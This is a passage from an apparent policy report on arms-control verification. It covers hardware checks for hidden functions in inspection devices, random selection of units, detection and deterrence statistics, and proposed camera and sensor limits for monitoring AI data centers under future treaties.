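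The result was still a detailed spectrum, and proving that it contained nothing sensitive was difficult. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, therefore added a circuit that counts neutrons only during agreed intervals. The circuit has about 500 ordinary electronic parts and no software, which is meant to make it easier for both sides to check.

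Faster neutrons reach the detector sooner, so a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy. The circuit counted neutrons that arrived 54 to 58 microseconds after each pulse, because uranium-235 absorbs many neutrons of those energies. For comparison, it counted those that arrived after 95 to 105 microseconds, at energies where neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 has a strong absorption line. The ratio of the first count rate to the second was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a hoax made of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. The difference was six times the measurement uncertainty.

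Depleted uranium is an extreme example of a hoax. If the ratio changed in proportion to the amount of uranium-235, removing a quarter of the uranium-235 would shift the ratio by about 0.03, or one and a half times the uncertainty. Inspectors would have to measure for about 16 times as long to detect this hoax as confidently as the depleted uranium one. The neutron source was unsteady on some days, so the published result uses only the two days when it was steady. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the circuit with plutonium or with hoaxes that differ in shape.

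Others are continuing this work. Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines zero-knowledge verification with machine learning. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) deals with the mathematics.

Every template test needs a reference warhead that the inspectors believe is real. One suggestion is to take it from a randomly chosen deployed weapon, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. The zero-knowledge method requires this warhead to be present at every inspection, so inspectors would have to keep track of it throughout the agreement. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state.

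## How a host can check for hidden functions

An instrument that displays only a red or green light could still record everything it measures. An information barrier is meant to prevent leaks, but its electronics and software could contain hidden functions. According to *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), the barrier shifts the verification problem to this equipment, which someone has to check for spyware and backdoors.

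Testing a device cannot rule out hidden functions. If a host tests a neutron counter on a hundred known sources and gets the correct count each time, it has good evidence that the device counts neutrons, but it learns nothing about how the device behaves in other conditions or about outputs that nobody was monitoring. A hidden recorder might start only when someone presses the buttons in a certain order. If a 64-bit code switched it on, a tester who tried a billion codes a second would need about 580 years to try them all.

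A test can therefore expose a hidden function by luck but cannot rule one out. To rule one out, the host has to examine how the device is built or ensure that a hidden function would be useless.

### Parts lists, refusals and single-frequency radios

The simplest method is to agree on the components in advance. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* of the INF Treaty lists the equipment for the gate at Votkinsk by maker and model, including the traffic lights and the Zenith computers that processed vehicle dimensions. Its list for travelling inspectors includes items as minor as a package of Kodak lens paper.

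At least ten days before a shipment, the inspectors had to give the host an inventory that matched the contents of every container to an entry on the list. The host examined the shipment, and installation could not begin until both sides had signed a joint inventory. The inspectors also had to hand over drawings and manuals before starting the work those documents described. They needed the host's agreement to substitute a different model.

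A host can use such a list to work out what each item can do, and it can buy the same model to study. But the list doesn't prove that the computer delivered is the same as the model sold commercially. Some entries were also vague. The electronic counter for the neutron detector was listed as a "modified" commercial model, and the list for the Votkinsk gate ended with cables and office equipment "as required".

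The host's right to refuse equipment gave it some protection against anything the list missed. At the monitoring sites, the host kept this right after the equipment passed its first examination. If the parties established during installation, testing or operation that an item could perform functions unrelated to the inspection, the inspectors had to stop using it and remove it from the country. The host did not have to show that anyone had used the extra function. Taken literally, the rule would exclude every ordinary computer, because a computer can run almost any program. Listing the acceptable computers in advance presumably prevented this.

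A host could also abuse the rule to get rid of an instrument that worked too well. START, the 1991 predecessor of New START, partly addressed this problem. The host could still impound a disputed item, but the inspectors could refer the dispute to diplomats or to the treaty's joint commission. Meanwhile, neither side could access the item without the other present.

The INF Memorandum was stricter about the radios that inspectors carried on patrol around the fences at Votkinsk and Magna. The radios could not contain any component that would let them operate on any frequency but the agreed one, and the host could examine them at any time. Until the inspectors had such radios, the host lent them its own.

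Fixing a radio's channel in hardware protects the host better than a promise to use only one channel, or a software setting that someone could change. If a radio takes its frequency from a single quartz crystal, for example, nobody can retune it without opening it and adding parts. The single-channel rule did not limit what the inspectors could say over the radio, although a host that knew the frequency could probably listen in. The host could also jam the channel. Jamming would be a minor nuisance to a patrol that could walk back to the gate, but a serious problem for a sensor that had to send an alarm.

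### Joint design and host-built equipment

If both sides design a device together, the host can study the plans before anyone builds it. MacArthur and colleagues recommend that neither side accept a "black box" from the other, meaning any part it does not fully understand.

American and Russian specialists tried joint design with AVNG, a plutonium-measuring system they tested at Sarov in 2009. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, recalls that they met twice a year early on and held monthly conference calls. Their narrow task helped. They had agreed on three attributes and assumed from the start that the system needed an information barrier, so Russia did not have to analyse what a leak might reveal. Luke thought the Americans would have had no part in such a discussion. He also thought the project had taken much too long, partly because of staff turnover and partly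 because of budgets and policy decisions outside the specialists' control.

MacArthur (2011) points out in *Joint Development* that joint design establishes whether a system could work, but not whether the finished system is working. Likewise, agreed drawings without a transmitter don't rule out leaks, because the device that arrives may not match them. MacArthur considers true collaboration much harder in manufacturing than in design. If one side supplies the instrument, the other can watch it being made, receive or build an identical copy, or choose parts at random. He also warns that joint development can create a false sense of security.

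A host can remove most of its doubts by supplying the instrument itself. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists two satellite navigation receivers "provided by the inspected Party", which inspectors used to confirm the positions of missile silos. A receiver that inspectors brought themselves might have recorded their whole route through a missile base.

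This left the inspectors with the opposite worry, that the host could have rigged the receivers to show false positions. On arrival, the inspection team's leader checked that both receivers worked and sealed them in a container, which the host's escort kept until the team reached the silo. The seal made it harder for the host to swap the receivers later, but a receiver that gave false readings only near certain silos might have passed the check at the airport.

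Luke assumes that the host will supply the equipment even after joint design, because the equipment has to meet the host's own safety and security rules. For AVNG, the Americans insisted on joint measurements of plutonium samples with known properties, which Luke considers useful but not ideal. MacArthur and colleagues note that the samples contain kilograms of plutonium and have to stay in the host's facility, so it is hard to imagine how inspectors could put one in the device without the host knowing which one it was. A dishonest host could then make the device give the expected answer.

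MacArthur and colleagues suggest replacing the samples with a generator that imitates the detectors' electrical signals. The inspectors could switch it between patterns, but the test would not cover the detectors themselves. As of 2012, nobody had studied either approach in detail.

### Choosing units at random

Random selection lets a host take some units apart completely and leave others undamaged for use. The INF Treaty allowed this on a small scale. The Soviet Union could buy one of the three American neutron detectors to study, and its experts could then partly dismantle the other two, without damaging them, while the Americans watched. If the Americans had altered one of the three detectors, the Soviet side would have had a one-in-three chance of buying it.

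A larger batch gives the host more to work with. Sandia National Laboratories built fewer than 24 sets of a newer detector for New START, so 20 is a realistic number. Suppose an inspector delivers 20 units and the host picks 5 at random to dismantle and keep. If the inspector has altered $a$ of the 20, and dismantling always reveals an alteration, the probability of catching the inspector is:

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{20-a}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}}$$

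If the host picks five of 20 units at random, the probability that none of them is altered is the number of ways to pick five unaltered units divided by the number of ways to pick any five. If the inspector has altered one unit, this probability is 11,628/15,504, so the host has a 25 per cent chance of catching the alteration. If the inspector has altered four, it is 4,368/15,504, and the host's chance rises to 72 per cent.

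The inspector therefore has good reason to alter only one unit, as long as it can make sure the host installs that one. If the inspector chooses from the 15 remaining units, it will pick the altered one whenever the host has missed it, which happens 75 per cent of the time. If the two sides draw the unit at random instead, the altered one has only a 1 in 20 chance of going into service.

| Units altered out of 20 | Host catches the alteration | Altered unit goes into service if the inspector chooses | Altered unit goes into service if the choice is random |
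|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 45% | 55% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 72% | 28% | 7.5% |

If the choice is random, the inspector's chance of success is at most 8 per cent, however many units it alters. This protection disappears if all 15 remaining units go into service at different sites, because any altered unit that the host missed would then be in use somewhere. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching an altered unit among 20, the host would have to dismantle 19 if the inspector had altered only one, or ten if it had altered four.

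START gave inspectors more choice than this reasoning would allow. Under the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, the inspecting side delivered one of each item for the host to buy or examine for up to 30 days. After the host approved the equipment, inspectors could store up to three more sets at each airport of arrival and choose which set to use. The host could partly dismantle these sets, but had only five days and could not damage them. An inspecting state could have provided an unaltered detector for the 30-day examination and delivered an altered one later.

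When the host builds the units, the inspectors have to choose which one to use and which one to dismantle at home, because the host could have altered some of them. Inspectors can learn about the copy in use from the dismantled one only if neither has changed since they were selected. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010), in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, point out that this is hard to ensure with a large instrument far inside the host's territory.

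One solution is to build the instrument from modules. One neutron counter design has six separate polyethylene slabs, so that inspectors can take home a slab instead of the whole counter. The modules cannot be too small, because small parts are easier to lose track of.

A host that dismantles the inspector's units can also study the instrument in detail and look for ways to make it give false readings. Both the INF Treaty and START let inspectors test a detector after the host had examined it. Under START, the detector's sensitivity had to be within 15 per cent of the value measured in the laboratory. Such a test would reveal a damaged detector, but not software that worked normally during the test and falsified readings later.

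The 25 and 72 per cent figures also depend on the host recognising every altered unit it takes apart. If it recognised them only half the time, the figures would fall to about 13 and 43 per cent. Researchers have shown that altered circuits can escape routine inspection.

### Simple and old electronics

A host is more likely to notice an altered part in a device that has fewer, larger parts. Designers of information barriers have long recommended simplicity, but Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, found that most had failed to achieve it. One American prototype used Windows XP, and an earlier device by Kütt and Glaser ran Linux on an 866-megahertz processor.

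Kütt and Glaser built a new device around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. They argue that such a limited computer leaves little room for hidden software, and that a chip maker in the 1970s could hardly have planted a flaw to defeat a device nobody had yet imagined.

The chip is also unusually easy to check. Enthusiasts have photographed it at high resolution and reconstructed its whole circuit, and others have built a working copy from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser planned to examine chips with X-ray microscopy and compare them with the known design.

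Their device runs a template test. A detector records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate, and the computer sorts them by energy into 12 bands. It then compares the bands with a recording of a trusted item:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

Here $M_i$ is the number of gamma rays in band $i$ from the inspected item, and $T_i$ is the number from the trusted item. If the trusted item gave 10,000 in one band, a count of 10,100 from the inspected item would add 1 to the total, and a count of 10,500 would add 25. Chance variation adds about 1 per band, or about 12 in all.

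Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt-60 source as the trusted item and added a little caesium-137 to make a fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of results were clearly separate. They set the threshold at 100 for the demonstration and left the real value to negotiators. The experiment shows that a computer from the early 1980s can do the work, but they tested it only on weak laboratory sources, not on weapon material.

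The argument from age applies only to the old parts. The prototype also needed two new circuit cards, one of which contained a commercial high-voltage module. Kütt and Glaser suggest replacing this module with separate components that both sides could inspect. The 6502 is still in production, so the host would need to confirm that a particular chip was old. Engineers have reproduced its circuit on reprogrammable chips, so someone could hide a modern imitation in an old case. The possibility of a swap concerns the inspector as much as the host, and X-ray examination would help both.

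The device still needs a program, which at 4,000 bytes is short enough for experts to read line by line. Both sides also have to know that the computer is running the program they read. The prototype loads it from a floppy disk. Kütt and Glaser were considering punched cards, which people can check by looking at the holes.

The neutron-counting circuit that Kowitt and colleagues published in 2026 avoids this problem because it has no program. Someone could still connect a hidden recorder directly to the detector, but the recorder would need its own parts, which would be easier to find among the circuit's 500 ordinary components than inside a modern chip. However, the circuit can do only one simple comparison.

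Governments have no treaty under which to try such devices. Now that New START has ended, no nuclear arms control agreement is in force, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*.

### Making a hidden function useless

A host that cannot rule out a hidden recorder can try to keep the inspector from getting the recording, for example by shielding the device. MacArthur and colleagues recommend that a device block radio, infrared, ultraviolet and acoustic signals, and that it store no secret information when switched off.

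Controlling custody of the detector is another safeguard. Under the INF Treaty and START, the neutron detectors stayed in storage at the airport between inspections. The INF store had two locks, so neither side could open it alone. At START inspection sites, the host's escort held the detector in position and took the readings while the inspectors watched. Each measurement lasted a fixed time, 150 seconds with the American equipment, so differences in measurement time could not reveal information about the objects.

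If the device never goes home, a hidden recording is of little use to the inspector. Under the two treaties, however, if a stored detector stopped working and its container showed no sign of tampering, the inspecting side had to take it home and tell the host what had gone wrong. An inspector could therefore recover a detector by making it break down. The clauses on faulty detectors do not mention a further examination by the host before departure. The risk was probably small because these detectors only counted neutrons, but it would be much greater with an instrument that recorded a full spectrum.

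Even a device that stays on site can leak information through its display. An inspector could secretly program a pass-or-fail device to report "fail" whenever the plutonium in a genuine warhead exceeds a certain mass. Each result would then reveal whether the mass is above or below that figure, and ten results with different figures could narrow the mass to about a thousandth of the original range. The host could detect this because roughly half the results would be false alarms, and could limit the loss by replacing the device after the first few.

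Custody protects the host well, but it gives a dishonest host time alone with the instrument. Under the INF Treaty and START, inspectors guarded against this by supplying the tamper-proof containers themselves, and on arrival they had up to four hours to examine the containers and test the detectors. If they found that someone had tampered with every container, they could use a spare set they had brought, once the host had examined it.

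These checks took place before the measurement. Afterwards, a host that feared a hidden recording would not want the inspectors to take the device apart. If units are selected at random, the inspectors can instead dismantle an identical one that has never been near anything secret.

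## What detection confidence a limit costs

Simple circuits, coarse readings and yes-or-no displays reassure a host, but they give the inspector less information. The inspector may miss more violations as a result, depending on what the limit removes.

Rounding a reading, averaging it with others or comparing it with a threshold can remove information about a violation but never add any. A capability limit therefore cannot improve a test, and it weakens the test only if it removes information the test needs. Suppose a treaty allows a missile to carry up to ten warheads. A device that counts the warheads and displays only "not more than ten" answers the inspector's question as well as one that displays the number. Abe (1994), in *Reentry Vehicle On-Site Inspection Technology Study*, reviewed warhead-counting sensors for the US Defense Nuclear Agency. Her study group assumed that engineers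 could build such a readout but expected technical and political barriers.

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, describes the quality of a test by the probability that the inspector accuses a host that has cheated and the probability that the inspector accuses one that has not. Demanding stronger evidence lowers both, so each sensor offers a curve of possible pairs. Limiting a sensor can leave this curve unchanged, or it can lower the chance of accusing a cheater at the same chance of a false accusation.

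Detection probability alone can be misleading. In 1979 American intelligence agencies rated verification as "high confidence" if it would detect a violation at least 90 per cent of the time. O'Neill points out that an inspector who always declared a violation would score 100 per cent.

### When a coarse sensor is enough

Suppose a plant declares that it enriches uranium to 5 per cent. A monitor's readings vary around the true value in a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The inspector accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of lawful readings, which puts the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above the declared value:

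$$T = 5 + 1.645\,\sigma \qquad\qquad P_{\text{miss}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{T - E}{\sigma}\right)$$

- $T$ is the enrichment reading that triggers the alarm.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measurement.
- $E$ is the true enrichment.
- $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell-shaped curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations.

The alarm is therefore set at 5.82 per cent. If the plant enriches to 20 per cent, the reading will almost certainly exceed it. If the plant enriches to 6 per cent, the monitor will miss the violation 36 per cent of the time. Averaging four independent readings halves the standard deviation, so the inspector can lower the alarm to 5.41 per cent and miss enrichment at 6 per cent only about 1 per cent of the time.

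| Sensor | Standard deviation | Alarm at | Misses enrichment to 20 per cent | Misses enrichment to 6 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse sensor, one reading | 2 points | 8.29 | Almost never | 87% |
| Finer sensor, one reading | 0.5 points | 5.82 | Almost never | 36% |
| Finer sensor, average of four | 0.25 points | 5.41 | Almost never | 1% |

The coarse sensor detects the large violation nearly every time but is almost useless for detecting the small one. Where lawful and unlawful activity differ greatly, as they did for the yes-or-no monitors at Capenhurst, the host can insist on a coarse sensor without much reducing the inspector's confidence of detecting a violation.

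A coarse sensor protects the host only if the parties also limit the number of readings. The average of 16 independent readings from the coarse sensor would be as precise as one reading from the finer sensor.

Averaging does not remove an error that affects every reading equally, such as a wrong calibration. If the finer sensor's error included a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a monitor averaging four readings would miss 13 per cent of the 6 per cent violations, instead of 1 per cent. Even with unlimited readings, it would miss about 5 per cent.

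Replacing the monitor's reading with a red or green light would not change how many violations a single test misses, because the inspector would compare the reading with 5.82 anyway. But the light would remove information that the inspector could use after an alarm. Suppose that 1 per cent of plants like this one secretly enrich to 6 per cent. Among 10,000 plants, the monitor would raise the alarm at 64 of the 100 cheats and 495 of the 9,900 honest plants, so only 11 per cent of alarms would be genuine. An inspector who saw the reading could treat 20 as near-proof and 5.9 with caution, but both would produce the same red light. A yes-or-no device therefore needs an agreed next step, like the opening of a canister under the INF Treaty.

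### What repeated answers reveal

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, enough to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. This limits how much the host reveals in each test, but the disclosures can add up if the inspector can change the threshold between tests.

Suppose an inspector knows that a warhead contains between 2 and 6 kilograms of plutonium and asks whether the mass is above 4 kilograms. If it is, the inspector asks whether it is above 5, and each further answer halves the remaining range. Ten answers would narrow the range from 4 kilograms to about 4 grams, so a host has good reason to insist on a fixed threshold. Once the inspector is 95 per cent confident that an item will pass, the next answer provides at most about 0.29 bits of information on average.

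Even with a fixed threshold, an inspector who can repeat a noisy measurement on the same item can estimate its true value. In the enrichment example, suppose the inspector takes 100 readings with the alarm fixed at 5.82 per cent, and 16 of them trigger it. That share would put the true value at about 5.3 per cent, give or take 0.1. The parties therefore have to limit the number of answers as well as fix the threshold. A device that averages its readings internally and releases one answer per item reduces the noise without this leak.

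The threshold itself may be sensitive information. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* points out that attributes have to describe real warheads, so the choice of attributes can reveal something about those warheads before anyone takes a measurement. If a host agrees to a test for more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, for example, the inspector can infer that its warheads contain more than that.

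Counting bits also does not measure how much damage a leak would do. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* proposes measuring how much an inspector learns from a whole procedure, given what the inspector already knew and which details the host most needs to protect. It treats this as a third test of a procedure, alongside accepting real warheads and rejecting hoaxes. The result depends on an estimate of the inspector's prior knowledge, which a rival state has strong reason to hide.

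The inspector can also combine the answers with other information. Daley warns that even narrow reports on AI computing could reveal a laboratory's development schedule when an analyst compares them with power use, satellite images and hiring. He wants designers to test how much their systems reveal when inspectors ask repeated questions and combine the answers with other data.

### The case for intrusion and the case for access

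Supporters of more intrusive monitoring argue that it deters violations as well as exposing them, because a host that expects to get caught has less reason to cheat. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration replaced the 1970s standard of "adequate" verification with a stricter "effective" standard that emphasised on-site inspection.

Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gives the condition under which a sensor deters. A host that would cheat if nobody were watching complies when:

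$$x\,(V_1 - V_3) + y\,(V_2 - V_4) > V_1 - V_4$$

- $x$ is the probability that the inspector challenges a violation.
- $y$ is the probability that the inspector accepts lawful behaviour.
- $V_1$ is the value to the host of cheating without getting caught.
- $V_2$ is the value of complying and having the inspector accept it.
- $V_3$ is the value of cheating and getting caught.
- $V_4$ is the value of complying and facing a false accusation.

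Suppose these four values are 10, 7, 3 and 0. The host then complies if $x$ and $y$ add up to more than about 1.43. Against enrichment to 6 per cent, one reading from the finer sensor gives a total of 1.59 (0.64 + 0.95), so the host complies. The coarse sensor gives a total of 1.08, and no alarm setting would raise it above 1.20, so the host cheats.

Under these assumptions, a limit does not weaken deterrence until the total falls below 1.43, and then deterrence fails completely. Weissenberger notes that a small mistake near that point can have serious consequences, so a safety margin is sensible. An inspector can also lose deterrence by trying too hard to avoid false alarms. If the inspector set the finer sensor's alarm so that only 1 per cent of lawful readings triggered it, the sensor would catch 37 per cent of violations, the total would drop to 1.36, and the host would cheat.

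The more an agreement is worth to the host, the smaller the share of violations an inspector needs to catch. If compliance were worth 9 to the host instead of 7, an inspector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would need to catch only 21 per cent of violations. Coe and Vaynman reach a related result in their bargaining model, where a workable agreement never needs perfect monitoring because the agreement itself leaves the host better off.

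The trade-off between transparency and security also supports the argument for limited sensors, because a host will not admit a sensor that reveals too much. Suppose a host has ten sites. It would admit an excellent sensor at only two of them, but would accept a limited sensor, which catches 64 per cent of violations, at all ten. The limited sensor is the better choice, because the excellent one would leave eight sites where it could not detect cheating.

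The Soviet Union held a similar position on principle. *Technology and politics*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in the 1980s, explains that Soviet negotiators wanted inspectors to collect only the information needed to check specific treaty obligations. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to apply this idea to telemetry, the radio data that a missile transmits during a test flight. The unratified SALT II treaty of 1979 barred them from encrypting telemetry when doing so would impede verification. The same data helped American analysts estimate both a missile's throw-weight, which the treaty limited, and its accuracy, which it did not.

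When the United States complained about Soviet encryption, the Soviet side reportedly asked exactly which data it needed. The Americans were reluctant to reply, because the answer would have revealed how they collected and analysed telemetry and where their methods fell short. Agreeing on a sensor limit creates a similar problem, which the enrichment example doesn't show. The inspector has to tell the host what the test depends on, and the host can use that knowledge to cheat. SIPRI's *Verification* adds that uncertainty about the watcher's capabilities helps deter violations. Publishing a capability limit removes much of that uncertainty.

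Limits may also be politically unstable. Daley argues that restricting data leaves doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand more access. More access then revives the fear of spying that led to the restrictions. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed those inspections. Daley treats both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept, which no calculation of detection probabilities could have produced.

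A better test can make a positive result weaker evidence of a violation. In a hypothetical example from O'Neill, an inspector replaces a test that catches 30 per cent of violations and has a 20 per cent false-alarm rate with one that catches 76 per cent and has a 10 per cent false-alarm rate. The probability that the host cheats falls from 53 to 12 per cent. Because cheating is now so much less likely, the inspector should be only 50 per cent sure of a violation when the new test indicates guilt, compared with 63 per cent under the old test.

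An inspecting government that wanted unambiguous evidence might therefore prefer the worse test. O'Neill also finds a case where a better test increases cheating, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent, because the inspector uses it to make fewer false accusations. He chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so they don't indicate how often it does.

### Combining several weak sensors

An inspector who cannot have one strong sensor may be able to use several weak ones. Suppose four sensors measure different signs of the same violation, and each alone would miss it half the time at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Their joint detection rate depends heavily on how the inspector combines their readings. The following figures assume independent, bell-shaped errors and keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent.

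| How the inspector decides | Violations missed |
|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 50% |
| Alarm if any of the four sensors reports a violation | 27% |
| Alarm if at least three of the four report a violation | 13% |
| Alarm if the sum of the four readings is too high | 5% |

The first rule for combining sensors performs poorly because four sensors have four chances to raise a false alarm, so the inspector has to make each one less sensitive. Adding the readings works best because it keeps the difference between a near miss and a clear pass. If the host won't release the readings, a device can add them behind an information barrier and report one answer, which is a stronger test than showing the inspector a yes-or-no answer from each sensor.

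*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* describes a small version of this idea. The device could combine counts from several time windows, each sensitive to a different range of neutron energies, without revealing other information about the warhead's isotopes. But a small difference in position between the trusted and inspected items could increase errors and would probably affect several windows at once.

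The sensors can also look for different activities. The Arms Control Association's *Probabilistic Verification* proposes that a denuclearisation agreement with North Korea should aim for a high probability of detecting at least one of many banned activities. If a secret weapons programme needed five such activities and inspectors had an independent 40 per cent chance of detecting each, the programme would have about an 8 per cent chance of escaping detection.

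*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* models two inspected parties and finds that inspectors should split their effort between them when each additional unit adds less detection than the last. When each unit adds more than the last, they should concentrate on one party chosen at random. An agreement that fixes the distribution in advance can therefore waste much of the effort.

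The main objection to relying on weak sensors is that they may share a blind spot. Suppose one method of cheating defeats all four sensors, and hosts use it in 20 per cent of violations. Even if the sensors together miss only 5 per cent of the other violations, they miss 24 per cent overall. Adding more sensors of the same kind could not bring that rate below 20 per cent.

Abe's study shows that this risk is hard to judge in practice. Sandia National Laboratories had combined a neutron detector with a gamma-ray detector to make warhead counts more reliable, and tested the system twice on a Peacekeeper missile. Neutrons and gamma rays pass through materials differently, so shielding that hides one may not hide the other. Yet both detectors would miss a warhead the host had removed before the measurement. Abe's group also found that nobody had collected enough data on any of the technologies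 to estimate their false-alarm rates or their resistance to deception. The tests therefore support combining the detectors in principle, but do not measure how much it helps.

Designers of AI agreements face the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification and raises the question of how many distinct layers of redundancy can be achieved. For example, two layers that rely on the same list of declared data centers would both miss an undeclared one.

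### Assumptions behind the numbers

All these calculations assume a known form of cheating and known error rates. The enrichment example gives the chance of missing 6 per cent enrichment in a monitored pipe. It does not apply to a host that draws off gas before the monitor, or to one that knows the alarm setting and enriches to 5.3 per cent, which a single reading would miss about 85 per cent of the time. Coe and Vaynman's model allows for missed violations but not for false alarms. Weissenberger's basic model, which gives the condition for deterrence, assumes that the inspector knows how much the host values each outcome. He extends it to an inspector who is unsure whether the host would always cheat, always comply or comply only when deterred, but that inspector must still assign a probability to each.

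Real data do not necessarily solve this problem. Seismologists can plot detection against false alarms using records of actual explosions and earthquakes, but O'Neill notes that nobody tried to conceal those explosions. A realistic curve would need a physical model of the concealment. The method disputed in the test-ban debates was to explode a bomb in a large underground cavity, which weakens the tremor. Daley describes the effect as real, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the method and the consequences of getting caught.

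SIPRI argues that each side in the US–Soviet competition had so many weapons that only a very large violation would have mattered, and that a large violation is harder to hide. This argument favours coarse sensors, but only when arsenals are large. In a state with no nuclear weapons, a violation that produced a single bomb would matter a great deal. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.

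## Limits on cameras, power meters and network taps in AI data centers

No treaty restricts AI computing, so no state has yet had to decide which sensors it would allow in an AI data center. The evidence consists of proposals, simulations and laboratory measurements, mostly from 2025 and 2026.

### What an agreement might restrict

AI developers do most of their computing on specialised processors called AI chips. A server commonly holds eight of them, and servers sit in racks, which are cabinets about 60 centimetres wide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and equates a 10-megawatt facility with roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about one chip per kilowatt.

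An AI model consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights. Chips train a model in repeated steps. In each step, they run examples through the model, calculate changes to the weights, called gradients, and update the weights. During inference, which means running a finished model, the chips only pass users' requests through it. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers guard them closely.

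An agreement might restrict the number of chips, the size of training runs or the kinds of use. Governments usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An American executive order in force from October 2023 until January 2025 required developers to report runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would exempt small training runs from monitoring. Inspectors would first check whether the chips it covers were running existing models or training new ones.

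### How the proposals came to include sensors

Early work relied on the chips themselves for monitoring. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that software built into each chip should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The host would keep enough records of each training run to prove how it had produced those snapshots, and inspectors would track chips through the supply chain. This plan is vulnerable because the host owns the chips and has the motive and time to tamper with them.

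*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes separate devices that states could attach to existing chips. Two of its six verification layers use such devices, one with network taps and the other with sensors for physical quantities such as power and temperature. The paper proposes that the host physically restrict how much data these devices can send out, and what kind, so the limit applies when data is released. It also warns that inferring a chip's work from outside is imprecise. Keeping errors small might require a sensor for every chip, while one per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

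The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative took a similar approach in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), which introduced "digital perimeters". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) builds on this idea and describes it as a way to create a binding record of the traffic that enters and leaves a cluster of chips.

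Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, five restrict the speed of connections between chips, and four include monitoring devices outside the chips.

### Cameras

Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that cameras in data centers could show whether declared chips leave the building, whether disconnected chips stay disconnected, and whether anyone changes the cables between groups of chips. An unrestricted camera would also record labels, computer screens, cooling equipment and the faces of staff.

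A limited camera would have a fixed view and coarse resolution. If each pixel covered 6 centimetres, a rack 60 centimetres wide and 2 metres tall would appear about 10 pixels wide and 33 pixels high, enough to show somebody wheeling it away. A face would be two or three pixels wide, too few to recognise. Small labels would be unreadable, because reading them takes pixels of about 1 millimetre, 60 times finer.

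Limiting the camera's resolution follows the example of Open Skies, and the host could check the limit with a similar bar target. The limit should come from the lens and the number of pixels, because software that blurs a sharp picture would leave the detail in the camera. The camera also has to be mounted rigidly so that nobody can combine slightly shifted pictures into a sharper one.

At this resolution, inspectors would not notice a technician opening a server and removing one chip, so they would also need seals on the server cases. The camera also could not show cables, which are only a few millimetres thick. The parties could add a sharper camera that views only a panel of cables, much as the Votkinsk scanner imaged only two strips of a missile. Alternatively, the host could make its network easier to check from a distance. Scher and Thiergart propose networking equipment with a physical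 switch between a slow and a fast setting. A handle that moved 30 centimetres would shift by five pixels in the coarse picture.

Suitable cameras may be hard to buy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers IAEA cameras ideal but notes that they are not sold commercially. It suggests a commercial model, the Axis Q6078-E, which has a security chip and digital certificates that could help show that its pictures are genuine. But the Axis can also pan, tilt and zoom. Those features are useful for checking an exporter's customer, but a host under a treaty would see them as extra capabilities. Under the INF Treaty's rule on unconnected functions, the host could have sent the camera back. An agreement would need a camera with the Axis's security features but without its motors and zoom.

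### What an energy total can show

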